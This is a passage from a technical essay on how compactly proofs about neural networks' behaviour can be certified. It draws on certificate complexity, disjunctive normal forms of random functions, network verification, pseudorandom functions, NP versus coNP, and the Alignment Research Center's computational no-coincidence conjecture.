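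Gross replied that a description can get longer while the trace gets shorter. Replacing a layer of a network with a much wider one, in which only a few units are active on any input, adds weights to write down but may reduce the work per input. With 20 times as many weights, of which 1% are in use at a time, a run takes a fifth as many multiplications, provided the checker needs little computation to confirm which units are active. Some language models already work this way. DeepSeek-V3 has 600 to 700 billion parameters but uses only a fraction of them on each input, so Gross expects even its brute-force proof to be about as long as that of a 40-billion-parameter model.

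A loop has a short description but a long trace. Suzuki and Wang show that a long text can have a short explanation, using the example of a few lines of code that print "01" a million times. The code is much shorter than the two million characters it prints, but a computer still has to run the loop a million times. Gross makes the same point, that a loop is a good short program but a poor compression of the trace. Running a network on every input is also a loop, with a forward pass inside it. To shorten the trace, a proof needs an argument that covers many passes at once, like the induction for the parity chain.

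A short description of a function doesn't prove that a network computes it. Filan suggested measuring an explanation by the size of its zip file. Gross answered that if a network computes the maximum perfectly, its function compresses to "it computes max", which describes what the network does but not how. The checker still has to connect this description to thousands of weights. In the work by Gross and others on small networks, this connection accounts for nearly all of the proof. Checking that an idealised version of the network gives the right answers takes little computation, while bounding the difference between the idealised and real networks takes about as much work as several forward passes.

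Gross counts the time it takes to check a proof, but not the time it takes to find it. Researchers may spend months studying a network, or train a second network to help interpret the first, and put the result into the certificate as a long string. Only the time the checker spends reading and using that string counts. A network may therefore have a proof that is quick to check even if nobody has found one.

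### A million random facts

The counting argument is stronger when the claim itself is incompressible. Suppose the claim is that a network correctly answers N yes-or-no questions whose answers follow no pattern. Stating the claim then takes about N bits, because the correct answers have no shorter description. The network must also store these answers, which takes at least about N/32 parameters of 32 bits each.

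A checker that never makes mistakes has to read the whole table. If it accepted without reading one entry, it would still accept after someone changed that entry and made the claim false. By the same reasoning, it has to read every weight that could change one of the answers. The weights it reads must determine all N answers by themselves, so by the counting argument they hold about N bits in total. If every weight matters, reading the table and the weights once takes about N + P steps.

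Brute force takes about N × P steps. For a million facts and a network with a million parameters, the two compare as follows:

| | Steps | Time at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| Read the table and the weights once (N + P) | 2 million | 0.002 seconds |
| Run the network on every question (N × P) | 1 trillion | 17 minutes |

With a billion facts and a billion parameters, the times are two seconds and 32 years.

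So even here, where the function has no short description and the proof has to cover all of it, we can't conclude that checking the proof takes as much work as enumeration. The checker must read a million table entries, but the brute-force trace has a million steps for each entry. The counting argument rules out proofs that take much less work to check than reading the table and the weights, but it leaves open everything between N + P and N × P steps. This is because it only measures information, and a checker that has read both the table and the weights already has all the information.

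A network can be run on every input in fewer steps than brute force takes. Running a layer on a large batch of inputs amounts to multiplying two matrices, and known methods multiply large matrices in fewer steps than the row-by-column method. These methods don't use any knowledge of what the network does.

Some networks have proofs close to the lower end of the range, even if the function is random. A threshold neuron can recognise a single input. For example, a neuron with weights 1, −1 and 1 and a threshold of 2 recognises the three-bit input 101, because the weighted sum reaches 2 on that input and no other. A network can store a random 20-bit function by using one such neuron for each of the 1,048,576 rows of the truth table. An output neuron multiplies each neuron's signal by the table entry for its row, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is at least 1.

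This network has about 23 million parameters, so brute force takes about 24 trillion steps. A checker can instead go through the neurons one at a time, confirming that each neuron's weights and threshold match its row and that its output weight matches the table. A short general argument shows that a network which passes these checks is right on every input. The checks take about 24 million steps, a millionth as many as brute force. Yet almost every function stored this way has no description much shorter than its truth table.

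Training doesn't usually produce such a tidy layout. The same weights may contribute to many answers, so a checker can't simply verify the facts one by one. Gross nevertheless sets parameters plus data points, rather than parameters times data points, as the target for a good explanation, and reports roughly reaching it for one part of a small network trained on modular addition. Checkers that make random choices can also approach N + P without a layout like the lookup table's.

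Gross told Filan that he expects compact proofs to exist only to the extent that networks don't treat every input specially. The lookup network is an exception, because it treats every input specially and still has a compact proof. Each fact has its own neuron, so the checker can confirm each fact without running the other million neurons. In a network that spreads its facts over shared weights, the checker needs some other way to avoid a full forward pass for each input, and the counting argument doesn't show whether one exists.

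## Proofs that divide the inputs into cases

The most common way to avoid running a network on every input is to group inputs that must all get the same output and check each group once. In their proofs about the largest-of-four transformers, for example, Gross and colleagues group sequences by their largest number. Larger groups mean fewer checks, but for most functions the groups are tiny.

### Fixing some of the bits

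Three-bit majority returns 1 whenever the first two bits are 1, so we can group the inputs 110 and 111 and write them as 11?. A group that fixes some bits and leaves the others free is called a subcube, and it contains 2^d inputs if d bits are free. The subcubes 11?, 1?1 and ?11 contain every input on which majority returns 1, and 00?, 0?0 and ?00 contain the rest, so these six subcubes cover the truth table.

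Complexity theorists use "certificate" to mean a set of fixed bits that forces the output, which is narrower than a string that a checker reads. *The Query Complexity of Certification* (2022) gives the standard definition. The certificate complexity of a function f at an input x, written C(f, x), is the size of the smallest set of bits of x such that f gives the same output on every input that agrees with x on those bits. C(f) is the largest value of C(f, x) over all inputs. For three-bit majority, C(f, x) is 2 for every x.

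A checker still has to confirm that the output is constant on a subcube. If it can only query the function, this can take a query for every input in the subcube, as Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) point out in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*. A checker that has the weights can do better. A threshold neuron's weighted sum is lowest when each free bit is set to minimize its contribution, so one calculation covers all 2^d inputs. In the majority neuron, two fixed 1s already bring the sum to the threshold of 2, and the third bit can't lower it. In a deeper network, the checker can carry lower and upper bounds from layer to layer, which takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. If the bounds are too loose to determine the output, the checker has to split the subcube.

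Large subcubes don't guarantee a small cover, because they may overlap. On 21 bits, majority returns 1 whenever any eleven bits are 1. Fixing those eleven leaves 10 bits free, so each subcube contains 1,024 inputs. But covering all the inputs where majority returns 1 takes 352,716 subcubes, by a theorem of Quine quoted in *Approximating Boolean functions with depth-2 circuits* (Blais and Tan, 2013). That is about one subcube for every three of the 1,048,576 rows with output 1, even though a single neuron can compute the function.

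Overlaps also matter for proofs of average accuracy, which mustn't count an input twice. The patterns 11?, 101 and 011 cover the inputs where three-bit majority is 1, without overlapping. *Certification complexity of Boolean functions* (2026) includes a variant of the measure, called unambiguous certificate complexity, for such covers.

### Covers of random functions

Suppose a coin toss decides each row of the truth table. An input x lies in C(n, d) subcubes with d free bits, one for each choice of the free bits, where C(n, d) is the number of ways to choose d things from n. Each of these subcubes contains 2^d − 1 other inputs, and all of them have to match the output at x. The expected number of constant subcubes through x is therefore

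C(n, d) × 2^(−(2^d − 1)).

For n = 20, this gives:

| Free bits d | Inputs in the subcube | Expected constant subcubes through an input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 23.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.000007 |

Most inputs lie in a subcube with three free bits on which the function is constant, but on average at most 15% lie in such a subcube with four. So it usually takes 17 of the 20 bits to determine the output.

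Even if the subcubes never overlapped, covering the whole table would take at least about 121,000 of them, so grouping reduces the number of cases by a factor of less than nine. Groups grow very slowly with input length. With a million input bits, the expected number of constant subcubes through a given input is 1.2 for d = 7 and less than 10^−33 for d = 8, so the group containing that input almost always has at most 128 of the 2^1,000,000 inputs.

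The cover is also longer than the table when written out. Specifying a subcube with three free bits takes about 27 bits, so 121,000 of them take about 3.3 million bits, while the table takes 1,048,576.

Mathematicians have studied these covers as disjunctive normal forms. A disjunctive normal form is an OR of terms, and each term is an AND of some of the input bits or their negations. Each term returns 1 on exactly one subcube, so the form is a cover of the 1s in the table. In *The Shortest Disjunctive Normal Form of a Random Boolean Function*, Pippenger (2001) reviews what is known about its length. Kuznetsov proved in 1980 that for large n, a random function needs at least about

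2^n / (log2(n) × log2(log2(n)))

terms on average. Korshunov proved in 1981 that a constant multiple of this is enough, and by 1983 had an upper bound between 1.58 and 2.62 times the expression, depending on n. Pippenger lowered this to between 1.39 and 1.54.

Kuznetsov's proof is a counting argument, which Pippenger restates using entropy. The form determines the function, so its terms together must carry 2^n bits. A term with many more than log2(log2(n)) free bits almost never fits a random function. This leaves so few likely terms that each term in the form carries only about log2(n) × log2(log2(n)) bits. Dividing 2^n by that number gives the lower bound on the number of terms.

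At n = 20, the expression gives about 115,000 terms for roughly 524,000 rows with output 1. This is only a rough guide, because Pippenger warns that none of these asymptotic results suit functions with fewer than about 20 input bits, and that the new upper bound has no practical significance.

### Parity is the worst case

Changing any single bit changes the parity, so parity is not constant on any subcube with a free bit. Its certificate complexity is therefore n at every input, and a cover needs 2^(n−1) subcubes for the 1s and another 2^(n−1) for the 0s.

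No function of n bits needs more than 2^(n−1) terms in disjunctive normal form. Pippenger explains that any function can be split into 2^(n−1) cases by its first n − 1 bits, and each case needs at most one term. For 20 bits, parity needs 524,288 terms, several times as many as the estimate for a random function. Pippenger notes that for circuits and most other measures, by contrast, a typical function is about as hard as the hardest one, and identifying an explicit function that hard is an unsolved problem.

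By description length, parity is one of the simplest functions, and some networks that compute it have very short proofs. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, describe one that Rumelhart and colleagues published in 1986. Its hidden layer has n threshold neurons, which all add up the input bits but have different thresholds, so that neuron i outputs 1 if at least i of the bits are 1. If k bits are 1, the first k neurons output 1 and the rest output 0. The output neuron adds the signals of the odd-numbered neurons and subtracts those of the even-numbered ones. The result is

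1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + ...

with k terms, which is 1 if k is odd and 0 if k is even.

For 40 bits, this network has 1,681 parameters. A checker can confirm in about as many steps that they follow the pattern, and the sum above completes the proof. A proof by subcubes would need 1.1 trillion cases.

Chiang and Cholak also construct a two-layer transformer that computes parity for inputs of any length. The first layer averages the input to find the share of 1s, and marks the position whose number equals the number of 1s. In the second layer, one attention head gives more weight to odd positions and another to even positions, and the difference between them shows whether the marked position is odd or even. The proof takes a few lines of algebra and applies to weights chosen by hand. Chiang and Cholak report that transformers don't learn parity in practice, though Rumelhart and colleagues found that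 the kind of network they studied could learn it from random starting weights.

A one-layer transformer can't compute parity. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves this using sensitivity, the number of bits in a given input that would each change the output if flipped. Parity on n bits has sensitivity n at every input. The paper shows that the average sensitivity of any function a one-layer transformer computes grows no faster than about the square root of n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

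Any set of bits that forces the output at x must include every sensitive bit, so C(f, x) is at least the sensitivity at x, but it can be much larger. A random 20-bit function has an average sensitivity of 10 but usually needs 17 fixed bits. Majority on 21 bits has an average sensitivity of 3.7 but needs 11 fixed bits. So although a one-layer transformer has low sensitivity on average, fixing a few bits may not force its output.

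Parity is the hardest function to cover exactly, but when errors are allowed it is exponentially easier to cover than almost any other function. Blais and Tan show that 2^((1−2e)n) terms are enough to get all but a fraction e of the rows right. With 10% errors on 40 bits, this is 2^32 terms instead of the 2^39 needed for an exact cover. Almost every other function still needs at least on the order of 2^n/n terms, even with errors allowed.

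Parity is also hard for logical proof systems that don't list subcubes. *Hardness of Random Reordered Encodings of Parity for Resolution and CDCL* (Chew, de Colnet and colleagues, 2024) studies formulas that require the sum of n bits to be both odd and even. Each half of the formula adds up the bits one at a time, as in the chain of parity blocks, but the halves take the bits in different orders. Refuting the formula amounts to proving that the two chains give the same result.

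The standard search programs for logic problems produce proofs in a system called resolution. Its only rule derives "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x". Chew and colleagues prove that for a random order, with high probability, every resolution refutation has at least 2^(αn) steps, where α is a positive constant. In earlier experiments, solvers began to time out at around 50 bits.

DRAT, a more powerful system that solvers also use, can refute the same formulas in a number of lines proportional to n × log(n). It allows steps that preserve whether the formula has a solution, even if they don't follow logically from earlier lines. So the length of a proof in one system can't show that a function is incompressible. This argument doesn't apply to hardness that holds for every proof system.

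### Explaining a single decision

In research on explaining classifiers' decisions, a "sufficient reason" corresponds to a subcube. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) treats a classifier as a Boolean function and gives the example of a college admission system that admits an applicant because she passed the entrance exam and has a high grade average. These two facts are a sufficient reason if together they guarantee admission whatever the rest of the application contains, and neither would do so alone.

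One decision can have many sufficient reasons. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) describes a decision tree whose answer for one image of a handwritten digit has 482,185,073,664 of them. Blanc and colleagues note that a classifier with d features can have, for the same input, a sufficient reason with one feature and others with d − 1. Finding a sufficient reason from which no feature can be removed is easy for a decision tree, but *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that no efficient algorithm always finds the smallest one, unless P = NP.

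Requiring certainty can make an explanation much longer. Consider a 20-bit classifier that copies the first bit, except that it outputs the opposite on the 19 inputs that differ from some input x in exactly one of the other bits. At x, changing any single bit changes the output, so the only sufficient reason contains all 20 bits. But the first bit alone predicts the output correctly on all but 19 of the 524,288 inputs that share it. Accepting exceptions helps much less for a random function. If up to 10% of the inputs in a subcube may have the wrong output, one can usually leave four bits free instead of three.

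*The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) studies the problem of deciding whether some set of k bits of an input determines the output with at least a given probability. Solving this exactly is much harder than an ordinary search problem, because there are many sets to try and each one requires counting how many inputs keep the same output. Sampling makes the counting easier, but even then no efficient algorithm can always approximate the size of the smallest set reasonably well unless P = NP.

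Blanc and colleagues avoid this by requiring success on only most inputs. Their algorithm finds sets whose size depends on the function's average certificate complexity, and tests them by sampling. This is useful when the average is small, but for a random 20-bit function the average is about 17.

These hardness results concern finding a good explanation, which a supplier could do in advance. The checker only has to confirm the explanation, but confirming an exact sufficient reason may require the same case analysis as any other claim about all inputs.

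The same set of features can also be sufficient at every input. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) shows that only one minimal set of this kind exists, whereas a single input can have exponentially many minimal sufficient sets. The minimal global set omits only features that never affect the output, and *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) notes that it therefore often contains nearly all features. For a random 20-bit function, the chance that a particular bit never affects the output is 2^(−524,288).

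### Splitting on the state of neurons

Verifiers usually divide the inputs by what happens inside the network. A ReLU neuron is active if its weighted sum is positive and inactive otherwise. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network reduces to a single linear formula, which is easy to check. *Learning to Split* (2025) points out that N ReLUs have up to 2^N combinations of states, too many to check one by one.

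Most modern verifiers therefore use branch-and-bound, which *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes as a combination of case splitting and bounds. The verifier first calculates bounds on every neuron. If these don't settle the claim, it picks a ReLU, considers the active and inactive cases separately, and calculates new bounds in each. It keeps splitting until it has settled every case or found a counterexample.

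The record of this search can serve as a certificate. In the scheme of *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), it is a tree that branches at each split, with a separate proof at the end of each branch. The same claim can have many such trees. In a small example in *Learning to Split*, splitting first on one neuron closes a branch immediately, while splitting first on another only establishes which of two inputs is larger. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of splits, and therefore the proof's size, could be exponential in the number of neurons.

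Whether neuron states make good groups depends on the network. In the 40-bit parity network of Rumelhart and colleagues, all the hidden neurons compare the same sum with different thresholds, so only 41 of the 2^40 combinations of neuron states can occur, one for each possible number of 1s. A verifier that uses this shared sum can prove in 41 cases that the network computes parity, even though parity has no useful subcubes. In the lookup network for a random 20-bit function, each input switches on a different hidden neuron, so splitting on neuron states produces 1,048,576 cases, one per input. Checking the neurons one at a time against the table avoids these cases.

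*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) uses branch-and-bound to find explanations for much larger networks. It considers only changes of limited size to the features. The usual method goes through the features one by one and frees each one if the verifier proves that the decision still can't change. If the verifier finds a counterexample or runs out of time, the feature stays fixed.

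The explanation may therefore be large because the verifier is too slow, even if few features matter. In a small example with nine features, three remain fixed, two of them only because the verifier timed out. For a handwritten-digit classifier with about 230,000 ReLUs, the explanation of one image covers a large part of the picture. The method of De Palma and colleagues instead labels pixels whose tests time out as unknown and keeps varying them while it tests the others. In the same image, it finds counterexamples for only a small part of the pixels.

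## Short descriptions without short proofs

The lookup network for a random 20-bit function has no short description, but a checker can confirm what it computes in one pass over its neurons. Other networks fit in a few kilobytes but seem to have no short proofs of certain simple claims about them. Nobody knows how to prove these claims without running the network on nearly every input. We can't rule out shorter proofs, because all the arguments against them rest on unproved assumptions.

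### Functions that only look random

A pseudorandom function computes its outputs from a short key, but no efficient test can distinguish them from coin tosses without the key. Such a test queries a function on inputs of its choice, then accepts or rejects it. It accepts a pseudorandom function with a random key almost exactly as often as it accepts a function drawn at random from all functions with the same possible inputs and outputs.

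In the 1980s, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali built pseudorandom functions from a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random. Suppose a generator G turns 128 bits into 256. To compute the function on a 40-bit input, apply G to a 128-bit key, then keep the left half of the result if the first input bit is 0 and the right half if it is 1. Apply G to that half, choose again using the next input bit, and continue until every input bit has been used. The output is the first of the remaining 128 bits.

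The truth table of this function has 1.1 trillion bits, or about 137 gigabytes, while the key and a program for G take a few kilobytes. Almost no table of that length has a description that short, but no efficient test can detect that this one does.

A neural network can compute the function with about one neuron per logic gate. A threshold neuron with two weights of 1 acts as AND if its threshold is 2 and as OR if its threshold is 1. A neuron with a single weight of −1 and a threshold of 0 acts as NOT. Any claim that is hard to prove about circuits is therefore hard to prove about some networks.

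Coin tosses can produce a claim that seems to have no short proof. Suppose y is the result of 256 tosses, and G is a pseudorandom generator that turns a 128-bit input x into a 256-bit string. A network computes G(x) and outputs 1 if the result equals y, and 0 otherwise. G has at most 2^128 possible outputs among the 2^256 strings of that length, so the probability that y is one of them is at most 2^(−128). The network therefore almost certainly outputs 0 on every input, in which case its function has a very short description, "always 0". But proving this means showing that no x produces y, and for a good generator nobody knows a way to do that much faster than trying all 2^128 inputs.

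Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist, though much of cryptography relies on them. Even if G is one, the claim might still have a short certificate, because the definition covers only tests that run without one. Ruling out short certificates requires a stronger assumption.

### Proving that a function has no short description

The minimum circuit size problem is to decide whether some circuit with at most s gates computes a given truth table. If such a circuit exists, it serves as the certificate, since a checker can run it on every row. Finding it is much harder. In Frandsen and Miltersen's encoding, a circuit with 1,000 gates on 20 inputs takes about 17,000 bits, so an exhaustive search might have to try 2^17,000 candidates.

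Kabanets and Cai observed in 2000 that a fast algorithm for deciding whether a truth table has a small circuit would break pseudorandom functions. A pseudorandom function has a small circuit and a random table almost never does, so the algorithm would tell them apart. Almost every table has no small circuit, but there is no known general way to certify this for a given table with much less work than searching through all the small circuits.

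Even an exhaustive search can't always determine a string's Kolmogorov complexity, because there is no general way to tell a slow program from one that never stops. Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s that formal proofs can't always determine it either. His argument applies to any formal system that proves only true statements and whose proofs a program can check.

A program can search all possible proofs, shortest first, until it finds a proof that some particular string x has complexity greater than L bits, and then print x. The program contains the proof checker and the number L, so its length is a constant plus about log2(L) bits. If L is larger than this length, the program can never find such a proof, because a program shorter than L bits would then print a string whose complexity exceeds L. The proof system therefore can't prove for any particular string that its complexity exceeds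 L.

A proof checker for ordinary set theory fits in a few kilobytes, which limits provable complexity to some tens of thousands of bits. All but one in 1,024 of the functions on 20-bit inputs have a complexity of more than a million bits, but ordinary mathematics can't prove that any particular one has a complexity of even 100,000 bits.

Someone who filled in a table by tossing a coin for each row can be confident that the table is incompressible, because they know how it was made. Nobody knows this about the whole function a trained network computes. The network's weights give an upper limit on the function's complexity, but no proof can establish a lower limit above Chaitin's constant. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that no short program does what a large model does. This may therefore be true of a particular model without being provable, unless "short" means a few kilobytes.

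Chaitin's theorem applies only to claims that something has no short description. It doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a network computes the maximum or never gives a certain output.

### Claims about every input

Complexity theorists classify claims by whether they have short certificates. A type of claim is in NP if every true claim of that type has a certificate that a deterministic checker can verify in time polynomial in the claim's length. For example, "this circuit outputs 1 on at least one input" is in NP, because any such input is a certificate. A type is in coNP if every false claim of that type has a refutation checkable in polynomial time. "This circuit outputs 0 on every input" is in coNP, because any input with output 1 refutes it.

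Every true claim that a circuit always outputs 0 has a polynomial-length certificate that can be checked in polynomial time if and only if NP = coNP. Most complexity theorists expect that NP ≠ coNP. In that case, for any polynomial-time checker and any polynomial limit, some true claims need certificates longer than the limit. The checker can't avoid this by trying every input, since that takes 2^n runs for a circuit with n inputs. A proof that NP ≠ coNP would also show that P ≠ NP, so it is unlikely to come soon.

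Certifying that two circuits compute the same function is just as hard. *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete* (Jordan, 2013) describes this as well known for ordinary logic circuits and proves it for circuits made from common reversible gates, whose input can always be recovered from their output.

This kind of hardness concerns the worst case and doesn't identify which circuits are hard. It also doesn't rule out certificates that are much faster to check than enumerating every input. Checking a certificate in 2^√n steps for n input bits wouldn't be polynomial, but with 100 input bits it would take only 1,024 steps, while the truth table has 2^100 rows.

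A sharper assumption comes from *Nondeterministic Extensions of the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis and Consequences for Non-reducibility* (Carmosino, Gao and colleagues, 2016). It concerns the claim that a given list of subcubes, each fixing at most k of n bits, covers all 2^n inputs. Such a list is easy to turn into a network, with a threshold neuron for each subcube and an output neuron that returns 1 if any of them does. The list covers all inputs exactly when the network always outputs 1. For subcubes that fix exactly 3 of 100 bits, the network has at most 1.3 million hidden neurons.

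The nondeterministic strong exponential time hypothesis is that for every ε > 0 there is a k for which no deterministic checker can verify all true claims of this type in 2^((1−ε)n) steps, whatever certificates it receives. For ε = 0.1 and n = 40, the bound is 2^36 steps, 16 times fewer than the 2^40 needed for enumeration. This saving grows with n, but under the hypothesis no checker can achieve it in the worst case once k is large enough.

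Carmosino and colleagues find the hypothesis plausible because none of the many proof systems people have tried on these claims is known to do much better than enumeration for large k. Two restricted forms of resolution provably don't. Carmosino and colleagues also show that refuting the hypothesis would establish new lower bounds on circuit size. Such bounds are notoriously hard to prove, so a refutation would be hard to find, but that difficulty isn't evidence that the hypothesis is true.

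### Checkers that toss coins

Carmosino and colleagues had intended to propose similar hypotheses, which they found equally plausible, for checkers that make random choices. But Williams (2016) proved in *Strong ETH Breaks With Merlin and Arthur* that such checkers can do much better than enumeration.

Williams's method is for circuits whose gates add and multiply numbers in a finite field, such as the remainders on division by a prime p. The output of such a circuit is a polynomial in its n inputs, with some degree d. Suppose a supplier claims to know the outputs of a circuit with s gates on K different inputs. The check works as follows:

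1. The checker labels each of the K inputs with a different number from the field.
2. For each of the n input positions, the checker finds a polynomial in one variable t whose value at each label is that input's entry in that position.
3. Putting these n polynomials into the circuit in place of numbers would give a polynomial R(t) of degree at most d × K, whose value at each label is the circuit's output on that input. The checker doesn't work R out.
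4. The supplier sends the coefficients of a polynomial Q and claims that it equals R.
5. The checker picks a random number r, computes the n polynomials at r, runs the circuit once on the results, and rejects the claim if the output differs from Q(r).
6. If they agree, the checker computes Q at all K labels to get the K outputs.

Suppose a circuit multiplies two numbers modulo the prime 101, and the inputs are (2, 3) and (4, 1). With labels 0 and 1, the two input polynomials are 2 + 2t and 3 − 2t, and R is their product, 6 + 2t − 4t². R gives the correct outputs, 6 at t = 0 and 4 at t = 1. A supplier who wants to falsely claim that the second output is 5 could send 6 + 3t − 4t². At r = 10, the checker's own run of the circuit gives 30, but the forged polynomial gives 40. The forged polynomial agrees with R only at t = 0, so the checker catches the forgery for 100 of the 101 possible values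 of r.

In general, two different polynomials of degree at most d × K agree on at most d × K points. If the field has more than d × K/ε elements, a false claim survives with a probability below ε. The checker needs about K × n steps for the n polynomials, K × d steps for Q, and s steps for the single run of the circuit. Up to logarithmic factors, Williams's bound is

K × max(d, n) + s

steps, whereas running the circuit on every input takes K × s. For small n and d, that is close to the N + P steps of reading the table and the weights once.

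The method works on a network if its weights are whole numbers and its neurons square their weighted sums. With three hidden layers, such a network computes a polynomial of degree 8. If it has a million parameters and each input consists of 20 numbers, the check for a million different inputs takes about 21 million steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, while brute force takes a trillion.

Williams also uses the method to certify how many of the 2^n possible inputs satisfy a logical formula. The supplier and checker first turn the formula into arithmetic by replacing "x AND y" with xy, "x OR y" with x + y − xy, and "NOT x" with 1 − x. They work modulo a prime larger than 2^n, which leaves the count unchanged. They then split the input bits into two halves and build a larger circuit that takes the first half as input and sums the formula's values over all 2^(n/2) settings of the second. Adding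 this circuit's outputs over all 2^(n/2) settings of the first half gives the number of satisfying inputs. The circuit's size and the number of settings it must be evaluated on are both around 2^(n/2), so the check takes around 2^(n/2) steps.

For 40 bits, that is about a million steps instead of 1.1 trillion, times a factor polynomial in the formula's size. A count of zero shows that the formula rejects every input. The supplier and checker can reduce the work further by exchanging several messages. With three rounds, the exponent falls from n/2 to n/4, but the supplier then has to answer questions instead of just handing over a certificate.

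The nondeterministic hypothesis still stands because it covers only deterministic checkers. The polynomials Q and R have degree about 2^(n/2), so a deterministic checker has to compare them at more than that many values of r to rule out any difference. Each comparison takes about 2^(n/2) steps, which brings the total back to about 2^n. Williams reduces the question to deciding whether two circuits of size about n compute the same one-variable polynomial of degree n. A randomised checker needs about n steps and a deterministic one about n². If certificates reduced the deterministic time to even n^1.999, the hypothesis would be false.

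Networks with ReLU neurons don't fit the method directly, because ReLU isn't a polynomial of low degree. A finite field has no negative numbers, so half of its elements would have to represent them. ReLU is then zero on more than half of the field, and a nonzero polynomial with that many zeros has a degree of at least about p/2. To hold 32-bit sums, p must be over 4 billion, so a single neuron has a degree of over 2 billion. For a million inputs and a million parameters, K × d is then far more than the trillion steps of brute force.

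Writing the network's arithmetic as logic gates doesn't solve the problem, because the degree can double with each layer, reaching 2^100 at a depth of 100. Williams restructures formulas to keep them shallow, and the 2^(n/2) bound also holds for circuits whose depth is small compared with n. Some networks with very long inputs might meet that condition, but 2^(n/2) would then be impractically large. Other protocols avoid the high degree, though Williams notes that they need more rounds of exchange, complicated techniques or cryptographic assumptions.

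### Surprising claims

A trained network that gets nearly every answer right is very different from a random one. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a "no-coincidence principle", that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. Eric Neyman restated it for circuits in his thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), as the idea that any surprising behaviour has a short argument that explains it. *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), which Neyman wrote for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, turns the idea into a precise conjecture.

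The conjecture is about reversible circuits with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The coincidence occurs when no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 20, 2^40 inputs end in 20 zeros. If the circuit acts like a random permutation, each of them has a 2^(−20) chance of producing an output that also ends in 20 zeros, so we would expect about a million to do so. The chance that none does is about e^(−2^20), or about 2^(−1,500,000).

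Neyman suggests drawing random circuits with n² layers of n three-bit gates. For n = 20 there are fewer than 2^232,000 such circuits, which is few enough that chance alone shouldn't produce even one with this property. Some circuits do have it, such as one that flips every bit, but they have it for an obvious reason.

According to the conjecture, there is an efficient checker that takes a circuit and an advice string of polynomial length, such that

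- for every circuit with the property, some advice string makes the checker accept, and
- for 99% of random circuits, none does.

This is weaker than a certificate, since the checker may accept some circuits that lack the property. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n. By the same estimate as before, it has about one such input-output pair on average, and the chance that it has none is 1/e, or 37%. The checker must accept every circuit that has the property, so once the advice points out the untouched bits, it may have to accept all circuits of this kind, even though most of them lack the property.

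If the checker had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which the Alignment Research Center also thinks is false. The 99% threshold avoids this. Earlier versions failed for other reasons. One used the property that a circuit always outputs 1, but a checker can test that on a few random inputs without any advice, and many natural kinds of random circuit compute constant functions.

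In the discussion under *A computational no-coincidence principle*, Neyman says that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. One commenter argues against it by citing Gödel's speed-up theorem, which implies that some true statements have only astronomically long proofs, and Stephen Wolfram's view that the behavior of simple systems often has no explanation shorter than the computation itself. The notes *refuting NCP*, which discuss earlier versions of the principle, predict that it holds for roughly compressible systems but not in general.

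The centre's researchers reply that a reason can be a heuristic argument that falls short of a proof, and that only some coincidences need a reason. Ten bits can specify any of 1,024 cases, so an event with a 1% chance in each case should occur in about ten of them by chance. The circuit property is so unlikely that it shouldn't occur by chance in any circuit. This reply answers the examples of programs that happen to stop after a certain number of steps, but it doesn't show that every sufficiently unlikely coincidence has a short explanation.

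The reply also applies to the network that compares G(x) with a random string y. This network was almost certain to output 0 on every input, so it is not a coincidence that it does. The conjecture gives no reason to expect a short certificate for claims like this one, which are true by default and may still have no short proof.

There is limited evidence for the conjecture. The centre's researchers proved a similar principle for graphs with far more triangles than chance would produce. With suitable advice, a checker can recognise these graphs in time proportional to the number of edges. But the researchers consider the reason it holds uninteresting and the setting too simple. They also generated small reversible circuits with the property and found that each had an obvious structure that explained the property. Small circuits are a weak test, however, because for n = 3 a random permutation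 has the property about once in 9,500 tries.

Another post, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, shows that under an extra assumption the 99% can be raised arbitrarily close to 100%, leaving aside the rare circuits that have the property. This doesn't prove that NP = coNP, because the time needed for checking might grow exponentially as the allowed error rate shrinks. The post leans towards the conjecture being false, but points out that disproving it would prove NP ≠ coNP. A disproof is therefore likely to be very hard even if the conjecture is false.

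Even if good advice always exists, finding it may be infeasible. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be obfuscated so that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its outputs. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues explore doing this with reversible circuits, assuming that long random circuits look random even to someone who knows what they compute. Whoever obfuscated a network could still supply the original program and the random choices used to rewrite it, which would be good advice. An auditor with only the finished weights couldn't recover either. The centre therefore hopes to record structure as training adds it to the weights, though it admits that it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example.

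In 2025 the Alignment Research Center turned to a more concrete goal, outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs (*Competing with sampling*, 2025). *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does this for the average outputs of wide networks with random weights, but the method produces estimates, not certificates.

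If the conjecture carries over to trained networks, the explanation of a network's accuracy could be far shorter than the truth table, though still about as long as the network. Neyman thinks advice of nearly linear length is probably enough for the circuits. The centre's researchers were asked whether "the network has learned a lookup table" would count as an explanation. They replied that an explanation would have to contain the same regularities as the network, such as the fact that "Obama" usually follows "Barack".

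## Proof lengths measured on small trained networks

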